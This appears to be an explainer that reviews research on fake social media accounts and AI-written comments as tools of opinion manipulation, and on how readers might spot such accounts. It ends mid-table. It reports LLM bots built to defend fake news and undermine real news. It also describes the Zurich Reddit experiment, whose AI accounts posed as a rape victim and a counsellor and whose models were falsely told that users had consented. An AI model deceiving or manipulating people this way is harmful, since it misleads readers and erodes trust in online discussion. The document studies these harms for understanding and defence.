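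It probably also matters whose majority it is. Participants' climate beliefs tracked their estimate of agreement among scientists much more closely (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match) than their estimate of support for the science among other readers (0.25). *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a later experiment by researchers at Cambridge and Oxford in which brief exposure to misinformation reduced people's perception of the scientific consensus, which tended to lower their own belief in human-caused climate change. Ten anonymous strangers have less authority than scientists, so a campaign that wants to change minds may do better to fake experts than a crowd.

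A fake crowd may have more influence on less familiar subjects. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, exposed 2,353 people to forged pro-Russian comments and found that the comments could change people's political opinions and make them less certain of their views. Many participants had presumably thought less about the issues than Americans have about climate change.

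### Comments written by language models

A language model can write for many fake accounts without repeating itself, which removes one of the easiest signs that the accounts are fake. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*, studied how such accounts affect people's judgement of news. They asked 176 Americans, recruited online, to decide whether political news stories were real or fake. The stories came from a set of 30, of which 17 were real. In a pilot study, people working alone mostly judged these stories correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

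Chance assigned each participant to one of three versions of the page:

- three comments by real people
- the same kind of human comments plus three by OpenAI's GPT-4o model
- the human comments plus three replies to them by GPT-4o

The model always defended fake stories and cast doubt on real ones. Both forms of interference made participants' individual judgements less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary). The gap between how often they believed real and fake stories shrank more, by 0.61 standard deviations with the added comments and 0.73 with the replies. Participants also became less willing to share real news, especially when the bots had written comments of their own, but their willingness to share fake news did not change.

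The effect was significant only for stories that conflicted with participants' own politics. Lu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: a comment calling such a story fake, or defending a false story from the other side's viewpoint, may agree with what the reader would like to think. This explanation may not fit exactly, because the bots opposed the truth rather than a party. If it is right, a fake crowd mostly makes people feel freer to follow their existing leanings.

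Lu and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought most people believed, so a shift in the perceived majority is only one possible explanation of the result. The bots' arguments may have been convincing by themselves. No group saw misleading comments written by humans, so the experiment cannot show whether a language model was more persuasive than a paid commenter would have been. Three of the six commenters were bots, which is a high share but plausible for a thread with many bots.

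*Examining the Effects of Social Media Bots on Online Discussions* (Heo, 2025), a dissertation about genetically modified food, has much the same limit. Heo compared posts written by a language model with posts from real people and older bots, and found that the language model's posts could subtly influence readers, who often struggled to tell them from human ones. However, Heo measured readers' attitudes to the food, not their perception of public opinion. These two studies show that machine-written comments can affect readers. The belief that they do so by faking a majority still rests on experiments with comments that people wrote.

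### Falling silent

In 1974, the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the theory of the spiral of silence to explain a series of last-minute swings in West German elections. Polls showed the two main parties level until the final days, but for weeks beforehand a growing share of voters had expected the eventual winner to win. She argued that people fear isolation and constantly watch for which opinions are safe to voice. Those who believe they are in the minority speak less, which makes their side look smaller than it is, so more of its supporters go quiet. The theory applies to morally charged issues, and it allows for a "hard core" who speak up whatever others think.

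Zerback and Fawzi's experiment measured participants' estimates of majority opinion and their willingness to discuss the issue, both on Facebook and offline. Supporters of expelling violent immigrants were less willing to speak in either setting after reading comments that contradicted them. The study covers the whole sequence, from invented comments to a changed estimate of the majority and reluctance to speak. However, saying you are willing to comment after one video is very different from taking part in a community for years.

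*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit and collected 439 responses. Because existing posts don't show what people leave unsaid, the researchers had GPT-4 propose contentious topics for each community and asked active members which were acceptable to discuss there. People who thought they were in the minority on a topic stayed silent 72.1 percent of the time and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were also less likely to up-vote posts that shared their view.

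If the minority posted about 28 percent of the time and the majority twice as often, then more than four in ten people who felt they were in the majority kept quiet too, so a lot of silence online has nothing to do with fear. Zhao and colleagues found a related gap on r/politics, a large forum for US political news, where 74.4 percent of shared links leaned liberal but only 58.6 percent of active members called themselves liberal. Self-silencing could produce such a gap, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also arise if one side enjoys posting links more than the other.

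Members were also more willing to voice minority opinions in communities they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more content. The researchers had expected moderation to help, because they thought people would speak more freely when someone kept abuse out. These are correlations in a survey, so they don't show that lighter moderation would make people more willing to speak. But a moderator who deletes heavily to clear fake comments from a flooded thread may make some real members more hesitant.

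Other studies have found the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Quieting the Commenters*, a review of research on news forums, describes work by Porten-Cheé and Eilders in which encountering disagreement online made people more likely to speak about a topic. It also notes that people who consider an issue important tend to comment regardless, though most of the research it covers supports the theory. *Spirals of speaking out* (Kunst, Toepfl and Dogruel, 2020) examined anti-refugee comments under German news articles. When the comments also claimed that such opinions were being suppressed, readers who distrusted media coverage of refugees became more eager to express themselves.

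A crowd of fake accounts may silence its opponents, provoke them or embolden its sympathisers. Emboldened sympathisers still distort the thread in the campaign's favour, and no platform would remove them because they are real people. Provoked opponents may work against the campaign, unless its aim is only to start a quarrel.

People can also stay partly silent while still commenting. Zerback and Fawzi draw on an older distinction between speaking out, which means taking a side, and speaking up, which means commenting without revealing an opinion. If somebody responds to a hostile thread with a joke or a question about sources, other readers can't count that person as a supporter.

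### How few bots could tip a debate

Experiments last a few minutes and involve one reader at a time, so they can't show whether silence spreads from person to person. In *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019), Ross, Pilz and colleagues instead simulated a network of simple software agents that react to their neighbours. In a highly polarised setting, bots making up 2 to 4 percent of the network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on the network's density and the bots' position in it. This result is the source of the frequent claim that a few percent of bots can turn public opinion.

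Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, reused the agents' rules and set them out in detail. Each agent holds one of two opinions and never changes it. Each also has a fixed tendency to censor itself, drawn at random, and a level of confidence that varies. The agent speaks when its confidence is higher than its tendency to self-censor, and is otherwise silent. At every step it compares the neighbours who openly agree with it and those who openly disagree:

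change in confidence score = (agreeing − disagreeing) ÷ (agreeing + disagreeing)

An agent with three agreeing and five disagreeing neighbours therefore loses 0.25. If two bots join the opposing side, the loss is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. Silent neighbours don't count, so if two of the three agreeing neighbours then stop speaking, the loss grows to 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The bots directly added 0.15 to the loss, and the silence of real allies added another 0.35. Repeated across a whole network, this process explains how a small number of bots can have a large effect.

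The bots' effect is smaller than the headline figure makes it sound, because the two sides start out equal in these simulations and either would win about half the time without bots. If the bots' side wins two times out of three, the bots have probably raised its chances from one in two to two in three.

The tipping result depends heavily on the even split. When Cabrera and colleagues varied the split in simulations without bots, the smaller side was much less able to keep speaking, and once it fell below about 30 percent, almost all of it went silent. The result therefore applies to closely divided issues and does not show that bots making up 3 percent of a network could make a fringe view look dominant.

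Vilone and Polizzi (2024), in *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system*, instead simulated 5,000 agents, including a minority that never changed its view. The other agents sometimes voiced their own belief and sometimes copied whatever most of their neighbours were saying. In one version, roughly 82 percent of agents privately held the majority view, but an average agent saw it in just under 60 percent of the opinions around it. After the researchers made agents less likely to speak when others disagreed, a few well-connected members of the minority quickly silenced most of the majority. So a fringe view can come to dominate in a simulation if its supporters are popular accounts.

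Popularity is the condition real bots are least likely to meet. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the best-connected agent determined the final consensus 60 to 70 percent of the time. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) reviews research which found that real bots tend to have many links to one another and few to human users. A campaign would first have to build or buy an audience, or persuade someone with a large following to repeat its message.

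A minority may also be harder to silence when a network is divided into communities. Cabrera and colleagues found that a single opinion was less likely to take over a network made up of many small, loosely connected groups. Banisch, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2022), in *Modelling Spirals of Silence and Echo Chambers*, reached a similar conclusion using a different model, in which agents learn from approval and disapproval whether to speak. In a network with no grouping by opinion, a minority of one third fell almost silent while the majority spoke nearly all the time. Once members of the minority had seven times as many links among themselves as in the ungrouped network, they always spoke and the majority might not. When both sides linked mainly to people who shared their opinion, both kept speaking. Much online political discussion is grouped by opinion, so a bot attack may be less able to silence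 people across a whole platform than in one mixed forum, such as the comments under a broadcaster's posts.

All these simulations keep private opinions fixed, which suits a theory of silence but leaves out persuasion. Keijzer and Mäs let beliefs change. In their model, an agent is more likely to adopt a belief from someone who already resembles it, and the bot keeps repeating its own beliefs. Bots that posted less and had fewer links spread their views further than busy, well-connected ones. The busy bots changed their contacts' beliefs so much that the contacts no longer resembled their other friends and couldn't influence them. This contradicts both the idea that more bots and more posts mean more influence and the importance of well-connected accounts in the silence models. Stukal and Philippov (2022) added in *Promoting a Leader or a Cause* that bots can damage the popularity of the leader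 they promote.

The models disagree because their builders chose different rules, and none of the rules quite match the experiments. Agents in the model by Ross and colleagues give every voice around them equal weight, while people in the climate experiment discounted a unanimous thread. Those agents also always lose confidence when outnumbered, while some of the people Kunst and colleagues studied grew more vocal. Agreement between simulations is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share methods. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) describes vocal minorities gaining outsized influence in networks of up to 2.1 million agents, but it generated those networks with a modified version of the 2019 algorithm. The 2 to 4 percent figure suggests that a small number of bots could be enough on a divided issue, if they are well placed and people respond to disagreement by going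 quiet. It can't be used as a threshold for judging whether a particular forum is safe.

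## How much real campaigns have changed opinions

Every participant in the experiments on forged comments read the comments, but on a real platform most people never come across a given campaign. Those who do encounter one see its posts among others from news outlets, politicians and friends. A defence can only reduce whatever influence the campaign has under those conditions. Researchers have tried to measure this influence mainly on Twitter, because the company used to release data on accounts it had traced to governments.

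### Who the accounts reached

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues linked survey answers to the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and October 2016, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and searched them for posts from the Russian accounts.

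About 63 percent of respondents had at least one Russian post in their feed, which would be some 32 million people if it held for all American Twitter users. But exposure was concentrated in a small group. One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average overstates typical exposure to Russian posts, because the median was zero.

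Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts were retweeted by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed, so refusing to follow suspicious accounts would not have blocked most of them.

A larger study, *Who is falling for foreign influence?* (Kokavka and Grinberg, 2026), used voter records to identify 664,744 registered US voters on Twitter and tracked their activity from 2017 to 2021. Of these voters, 3.8 percent, or about 25,000 people, had directly followed an account that Twitter had identified as part of a covert state operation. Exposure was again concentrated, with 1 percent of voters receiving 73.2 percent of the operations' political content. During the 2020 election, after Twitter had removed many of the accounts, only 0.02 percent of the voters, or around 130 people, still followed one.

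Followers were 49 years old on average, compared with 41 for everyone else, and tended to follow many accounts. The operations often mentioned politicians, presumably to get a response from someone prominent. But Kokavka and Grinberg found that other ordinary voters in the study had relayed 95.9 percent of the content that reached people.

In the later study, Republicans were less likely than others to follow the accounts, but in 2016 strong Republicans had the most Russian posts in their feeds. The difference probably comes from the campaigns, since the accounts that voters followed in the later study came from Iran, China and Turkey, while the Russian campaign in 2016 favoured Donald Trump. The results therefore don't show that one party's voters are more vulnerable in general. Both studies measured what was available in people's feeds, which may be much more than they read.

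### Whether opinions moved

Eady and colleagues measured opinions, which Kokavka and Grinberg did not. Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, on scales from 0 to 100, and placed Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same scales. The researchers compared each person's answers in April with their answers just before the election, and checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed more.

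The researchers found no evidence that the campaign had changed people's opinions. The estimated relationships were about 0.05 standard deviations for positions on the issues and 0.06 for how far apart people thought the candidates were. Because failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, the researchers also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect.

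For voting, they estimated that the Russian posts lowered Trump's support among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a 1.15-point decrease to a 0.78-point increase. The top of that range is about equal to Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even the highest figure would mean a much smaller change across the whole electorate.

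These estimates depend heavily on the few people who had many Russian posts in their feeds, most of whom already supported Trump and had little room to move towards him. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the result could have been different if the posts had reached other people. Exposure to the posts also wasn't random, so they don't claim to have measured cause and effect.

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect of contact with the Russian accounts on any of six measures, which covered feelings about the other party, political ideology and the political accounts that people followed. Contact included liking or retweeting a post, following an account, or having a friend who mentioned one. The 1,239 participants were all Republicans or Democrats who used Twitter at least three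 times a week, and YouGov surveyed them in October and November 2017. The researchers compared 44 people who first had contact between the two surveys with 1,106 who had none.

By a rough calculation, a simple comparison with a group of just 44 people would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The AI commenters in the experiment by Lu, Lim and Yin made people's judgements of news less accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and this comparison could easily have missed an effect of that size. Because the group was so small, the researchers ran a second test on 213 people who had contact at some point between early 2016 and April 2018. It also found no effect, but it used only one question, which asked people to place themselves on a five-point scale of ideology.

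Bail and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for their results. The people most likely to have contact with the accounts followed mostly politicians from their own side, so their opinions were already hard to change. Those who had contact directed, on average, only 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets at the Russian accounts.

One study, *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020), looked at a broader group of users over a longer period and did find significant differences in how they behaved before and after contact with the Russian accounts. These differences are weak evidence of influence, because people may run into political accounts just as they become more interested in politics for other reasons, such as an approaching election.

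### What these studies leave out

The studies that found no effect did not test the mechanism described in the previous section. Eady and colleagues collected posts only from accounts that people followed, so they would not have counted a fake reply under a newspaper's post as exposure. Neither they nor Bail and colleagues asked respondents what they thought most people believed, or whether they had kept quiet because they felt outnumbered. A campaign could have distorted people's beliefs about what the majority thought without changing their own positions on tariffs, and these surveys would not have detected it.

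Both studies also covered only one platform in one country, and Bail and colleagues' main test covered only one month, after Twitter had suspended many of the Russian accounts. American voters had strong opinions about Trump and Clinton by late 2016, so the results may not carry over to less familiar subjects.

Surveys of voters also can't show whether a campaign has influenced journalists or politicians. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described their attempt to measure something closer to this. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had spread the stories between 2023 and 2025, usually with the help of social media influencers. Each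 story contained a distinctive word, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", that people had hardly ever used about Zelenskyy, so the researchers could check how many of the X posts mentioning him contained that word.

In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8 percent of the discussion of Zelenskyy on X. Linvill argues that this can matter even if nobody changes their mind, because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reported that JD Vance, the US vice president, had repeated one of these stories.

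The 8 percent figure is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many people believed the stories, since a post mocking the Cartier story also contains the word "Cartier". The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, and a story that failed completely would be less likely to be documented. Because the campaign relied on influencers with real audiences, the figure is also little evidence of what a crowd of fake commenters could achieve.

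A campaign may also do most of its damage to a small number of targets. In *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026), Linvill said there was "no chance" that Spamouflage, the long-running Chinese network, would tip the balance in any real political conversation. He considered it more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts frequently harass members of the Chinese diaspora. A national survey would hardly detect this effect even if the harassment silenced every target.

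### AI-written replies and the Reddit experiment

The studies that linked voters to state-run Twitter accounts cover 2016 to 2021, before chatbots became widely available. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the most widely discussed test of AI-written replies on a real forum, without the participants' knowledge. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing can award its author a "delta", a symbol that acknowledges a change of view.

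According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI-powered accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The software used one of three methods, chosen at random for each post. Language models wrote 16 drafts of each reply, another model picked one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The researchers then calculated the share of replies that earned a delta.

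| Author of the reply | What the model had to work with | Share earning a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on the forum | The post, plus training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | Not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

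The personalised replies did better than 99 percent of the individual users in the comparison. The researchers also reported that nobody on the forum had voiced concern that AI might have written the comments.

The experiment caused an uproar when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) described accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had not asked for consent and had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers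 had falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks to be minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and that the university said the results would not be published. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Losing that trust harms the forum's members whether or not the replies changed anyone's mind.

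The measurement also has serious problems. The researchers discarded every post that its author or someone else later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people were more likely to delete a post when the replies annoyed them, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 AI comments, a rate of under 8 percent, although the comment count probably includes follow-ups in the same conversations.

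The comparison with humans is even less controlled. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI methods but not to human commenters, who wrote what and when they liked, with no tournament to select their best draft. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for the forum's reward system or for other bots, so some of the posters they persuaded may have been AI too.

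Even a flawless version of this experiment would be weak evidence about real campaigns. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to change their minds, unlike nearly everyone who reads the comments under a news story. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy during a debate, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a week later. Each AI account argued alone, whereas a coordinated campaign tries to make a view look popular. The experiment was more like a real campaign in that its accounts invented personal histories to sound credible, as troll accounts do.

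Controlled experiments provide better evidence that AI can persuade people. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations between AI models and voters in three countries. The models persuaded mostly by offering relevant facts and evidence, not all of them accurate, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reported on this work and a related study in *Science*, and noted that the chatbots often changed views more than television advertisements do. Their effectiveness did not come from tailoring arguments to the individual, which fits the tiny gap between the personalised and generic replies on Reddit. But a real campaign has to keep strangers in a conversation that study participants have already agreed to have.

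### The dispute over the size of the threat

Researchers who think the fear of bots goes beyond the evidence have a strong case about campaigns like the one in 2016. Bail and colleagues cite a review of field experiments that estimated the average effect of ordinary campaign contact on votes at zero. A foreign company posing as Americans should find it even harder than American parties do to persuade American voters, because it also has to overcome differences of language and culture.

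Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded and so damaging their trust in elections. They did not measure this effect, but it is plausible, and a badly designed awareness campaign could add to it.

People may also be too quick to attribute their opponents' support to bots. In October 2026, claims went viral that strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced bots promoting Trump's MAGA movement and two right-wing parties, Germany's AfD and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. This removes the supposed proof that the accounts were bots, though it doesn't prove that all of them were genuine, since bots could run on other computers.

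Those who are more worried reply that campaigns from 2016 and 2017 are a poor guide to what AI can now do. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* described a study of almost 23,000 articles on DCWeekly, a website in a Russian-backed propaganda network. After its operators began using AI, they doubled their output and the articles stayed as persuasive as before. The predicted AI swarms would also hold conversations with thousands of people at once. Exposure was low in 2020 partly because of Twitter's own removals, so the low figure is a poor reason to stop such removals. Kokavka and Grinberg warn that X is now more permissive.

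The disagreement is largely about whether anyone will read what the AI writes. DCWeekly's articles became more numerous but not more convincing, and more articles are of little use without more readers. The comments that Iranian operators wrote with ChatGPT in 2026 drew very little attention. But a reply needs no followers, because the person it answers will probably see it. The 2016 accounts depended mostly on retweets, so we can't judge from the null results of that period how much a patient, well-informed reply would achieve.

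A study like Eady and colleagues' could answer much of this if it also included replies and a question about what respondents think the majority believes. Researchers would need a reliable list of the fake accounts, which Twitter provided for 2016 but X did not provide for the Chinese bot farm on its platform. Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that the Clemson team had worked mostly from counts of posts, which are easier to obtain than the posts themselves. Counts can show how much people are talking about a story, but not who read it or what they thought afterwards.

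## How to judge whether a single account is fake

Someone who gets a suspicious reply can't see the platform's login data, so they have to rely on the profile, the posts and whatever other sources can confirm. This evidence can expose some fake accounts, but it rarely proves that an account is genuine.

Even a reader who could always recognise machine-written text would make many mistakes about which accounts are fake. The person behind a troll account may type every word by hand, and plenty of real people let a chatbot tidy up their posts.

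### Checking the account

The profile is a good place to start, because its owner may have made claims that somebody else can confirm. *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes several invented people who fooled others for a while, including Melvin Redick of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, whom Russian operators created to spread anti-Clinton messages before the 2016 election. The researchers modelled a test persona on him, with a named high school in Philadelphia and a degree from Indiana University of Pennsylvania. Claims like these can be checked with classmates or against an alumni list. A profile that says only "mum, patriot, dog lover" can't be checked, but many real people write the same, so it is no reason for suspicion.

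The next step is to look for traces outside the platform that the account's owner could not have made alone, such as an employer's staff page or race results in a local paper. A matching account on another platform doesn't count, since the same person may run both. "Alice Donovan", a supposed freelance journalist invented by Russian intelligence, had accounts on several platforms. Press coverage and bylines are weaker evidence than they look, because fake people have had both. "Jenna Abrams", another Russian invention, lasted three years and got stories into mainstream news outlets, and the Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in 2026 had real bylines for their seven fake journalists. Finding no outside traces is also only weak evidence that an account is fake, because many real people use a pseudonym or keep their lives offline.

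Profile photos have become less informative. A reverse image search that finds the same face under another name is still strong evidence of a fake, but a newly generated face has no earlier copy to find. It may not look odd, either. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated AI-made faces as realistic and more trustworthy than real ones.

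The posting history is probably the most useful thing a user can see. A language model can write a thousand varied posts in an afternoon, but its operator can't backdate them. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) mentions a proposal to base detection on account history for this reason. History can still mislead, because a patient campaign can age its accounts, and others buy or hijack old ones. Scrolling back can reveal breaks, such as a long silence followed by a new name, language and set of interests. Several of these changes together are hard to explain innocently. A change of subject alone is much weaker evidence, since real people's interests also follow the news.

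Posting times can help a little. If someone who claims to live in Ohio posts only during office hours in another part of the world, the claim is worth checking, though shift workers and emigrants also post at odd hours. Operators can schedule posts, so plausible hours are no evidence that an account is genuine. The number of posts is also a poor guide, since some real people post all day.

Before language models, repetition gave many bots away. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), early bots were easy to catch with simple rules, such as a limit on duplicate messages. Searching for a distinctive sentence from a suspicious post is still worthwhile. If thirty accounts have posted it word for word, the copies have a common source, though the accounts are not necessarily part of a campaign. If nobody else has posted it, you have learned almost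 nothing.

Finally, a user can look at who interacts with the account. Replies from people who evidently know its owner, such as those that mention shared memories or include photographs taken by others, are decent evidence of a real person. Accounts that only praise one another are a bad sign, as in the fox8 network, though friends and fan groups can look similar. Follower counts are weak evidence because followers can be bought.

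Questioning the account is not a reliable test. In the experiment by Radivojevic and colleagues, described below, participants could talk with the accounts they were judging and still got most of them wrong. A language model can easily make up personal details, such as a favourite local restaurant. A video call or a meeting in person would be better evidence, but few people would arrange one to check who wrote a comment.

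### Signs that mislead

Many people distrust a username that ends in a long string of digits. Twitter generates such names automatically, and Elmas found them on 8.8 percent of ordinary active accounts. The share was only slightly higher, 9.6 percent, among accounts that people looked up between 2020 and 2023 on Botometer, a free Indiana University website that scored how automated a Twitter account looked. An account that someone looked up isn't necessarily fake, so this comparison can't show how many fake accounts have such names. Accounts no more than 30 days old are about as common, at 9.2 percent of active accounts.

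*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists the ratio of followers to accounts followed among the early rules for detecting bots, together with a high posting rate, a recent account creation date and tight clusters of accounts. More advanced bots got around these rules by behaving more like people, and the rules also flagged some real users.

Writing style is the least reliable sign. People once looked for bad grammar, and many now look for prose that is too good. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants failed to pick out the human conversation in 39 percent of cases. Many said the AI-written conversations were too polite and formal, with no slang or swearing. That may have been true of those conversations, but an operator can ask a model for slang, and some real people are polite.

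### How much a sign is worth

Two numbers describe how well a sign works. The hit rate is the share of fake accounts that it correctly marks as fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real accounts that it wrongly marks. What a user wants to know is something else, namely how likely a marked account is to be fake. That also depends on the base rate, the share of accounts in that place that are fake:

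share of marked accounts that are fake = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose half of all fake accounts had names ending in digits. Nobody knows the true share for fake accounts, but 8.8 percent is a reasonable estimate for real ones. In a forum with 10 fake accounts and 990 real ones, about 5 fake accounts and 87 real ones would have such names. Only about 5 percent of the accounts with such names would be fake. Digits would be nearly useless for spotting fakes in this forum because it has so many more real accounts.

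The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. The last column uses averages from a 2022 experiment, described below, in which people identified 60 percent of bots and mistook 23 percent of real accounts for bots.

| Base rate | Marked accounts that are fake, using digits in the name | Marked accounts that are fake, using people's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 23% | 12% |
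| 25% | 65% | 46% |
| 50% | 85% | 72% |

The relevant base rate for judging a reply's author is the share of replies that come from fake accounts, so the same sign of fakery deserves more weight in a heated political thread than in a quiet forum.

Several signs together can overcome a low base rate if they are independent. At a base rate of 1 percent, two signs as strong as the digits would raise the chance that an account is fake to about 25 percent, and three would raise it to 65 percent. But signs are often related. A new account usually has few followers and a short history, so together these are closer to one sign than three. A single rare sign, such as a stolen photograph, can be stronger evidence than all three because hardly any real accounts have it.

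A plain accuracy score mixes sensitivity, the ability to tell fake accounts from real ones, with threshold, the amount of evidence a judge needs before saying "fake", so psychologists who study such judgements separate the two. A more suspicious judge has a lower threshold and will catch more fakes but also accuse more real people, without being any better at telling them apart. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two factors in judgements of true and false information, and adds a third, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's own views.

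The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Pure guessing gives 0. A simpler measure, discernment, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

### How well people do

The last column of the table comes from an experiment by Kats and Sharif (2022), *I Have No Idea What a Social Bot Is*. They showed 297 people, recruited online and mostly living in Europe, screenshots of 20 Twitter accounts, half of them bots. Participants misjudged 31.7 percent of the accounts on average, and nobody got all 20 right. They missed 40 percent of the bots and mistook 23 percent of the other accounts for bots. Fake followers, which exist to inflate follower counts, were by far the hardest bots to recognise, and people often misjudged parody accounts. Reading a short definition of a bot halfway through didn't improve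 their results overall.

The researchers repeated the test with 139 volunteers at their own software company. The employees had a lower threshold for calling an account a bot than the first group, but they were no better at telling bots from other accounts. They missed fewer bots (34 percent) but falsely accused more of the other accounts (31 percent). Discernment was 37 points in the first group and 35 among the employees, and d′ works out at about 1.0 and 0.9.

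These participants knew they were looking for bots, so Kats and Sharif expect ordinary users to do worse. But each screenshot showed only the profile and typically two tweets, so participants could not scroll through the account's history or check a claim elsewhere. People who check an account carefully might do better than participants did on first impressions.

In *Duped by Bots* (2022), Kenny and colleagues asked 113 Americans to judge whether 50 Twitter profiles belonged to bots or humans. Participants were only modestly able to tell the two apart and clearly tended to answer "human", although about half of the profiles probably belonged to bots. Those with stronger analytical reasoning did better, while those with more social media experience did worse. Participants were also more likely to suspect accounts whose politics differed from their own.

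Two detection programs, one of them Botometer, supplied the "correct" answers in this study, so sensitivity here means agreement with the software. The researchers also chose profiles spread evenly from almost certainly human to almost certainly automated, so the programs' scores for many of them were inconclusive. Leaning towards "human" would be a mistake in a test where half the accounts are bots, but it is sensible in most real-life settings, where far fewer are.

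#### Bots driven by language models

People were worse at spotting bots in the first experiments with language models. Radivojevic and colleagues put 36 students and 30 bots on a private copy of Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter, for three rounds of four days each. The bots used GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. Participants knew that bots were present but correctly identified whether other users were bots or humans only 42 percent of the time. The persona a bot played affected the results more than which model it used.

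Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, then showed posts from that experiment to 1,095 people, who also got 42 percent right. Participants said emojis, hashtags, formal wording and a lack of emotion had made them suspicious. Only two people judged every post correctly.

The study's design explains much of why people scored below the 50 percent or so expected from guessing. Bots had written 85 percent of the responses in the original discussions, so anyone who leaned towards answering "human" would score badly. The human participants had also played invented characters from the same instructions as the bots, which probably made them sound less natural. Every account had a name like "User1", with no photograph, biography or history. The two studies are good evidence that people can't recognise a fake from its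 text, but they gave participants almost nothing else to judge by.

#### Bots that adapt

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied bots that had learned by trial and error how to spread a message without setting off a detection program. Over five days, 80 of them promoted four views, such as support for a wealth tax, on an experimental social network. Of the 225 Americans recruited, 86 took an active part and reported accounts they suspected of being bots. The researchers scored these participants from 0 to 1, combining the share of bots they caught with the share of their reports that were right.

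| Comparison | First group | Second group |
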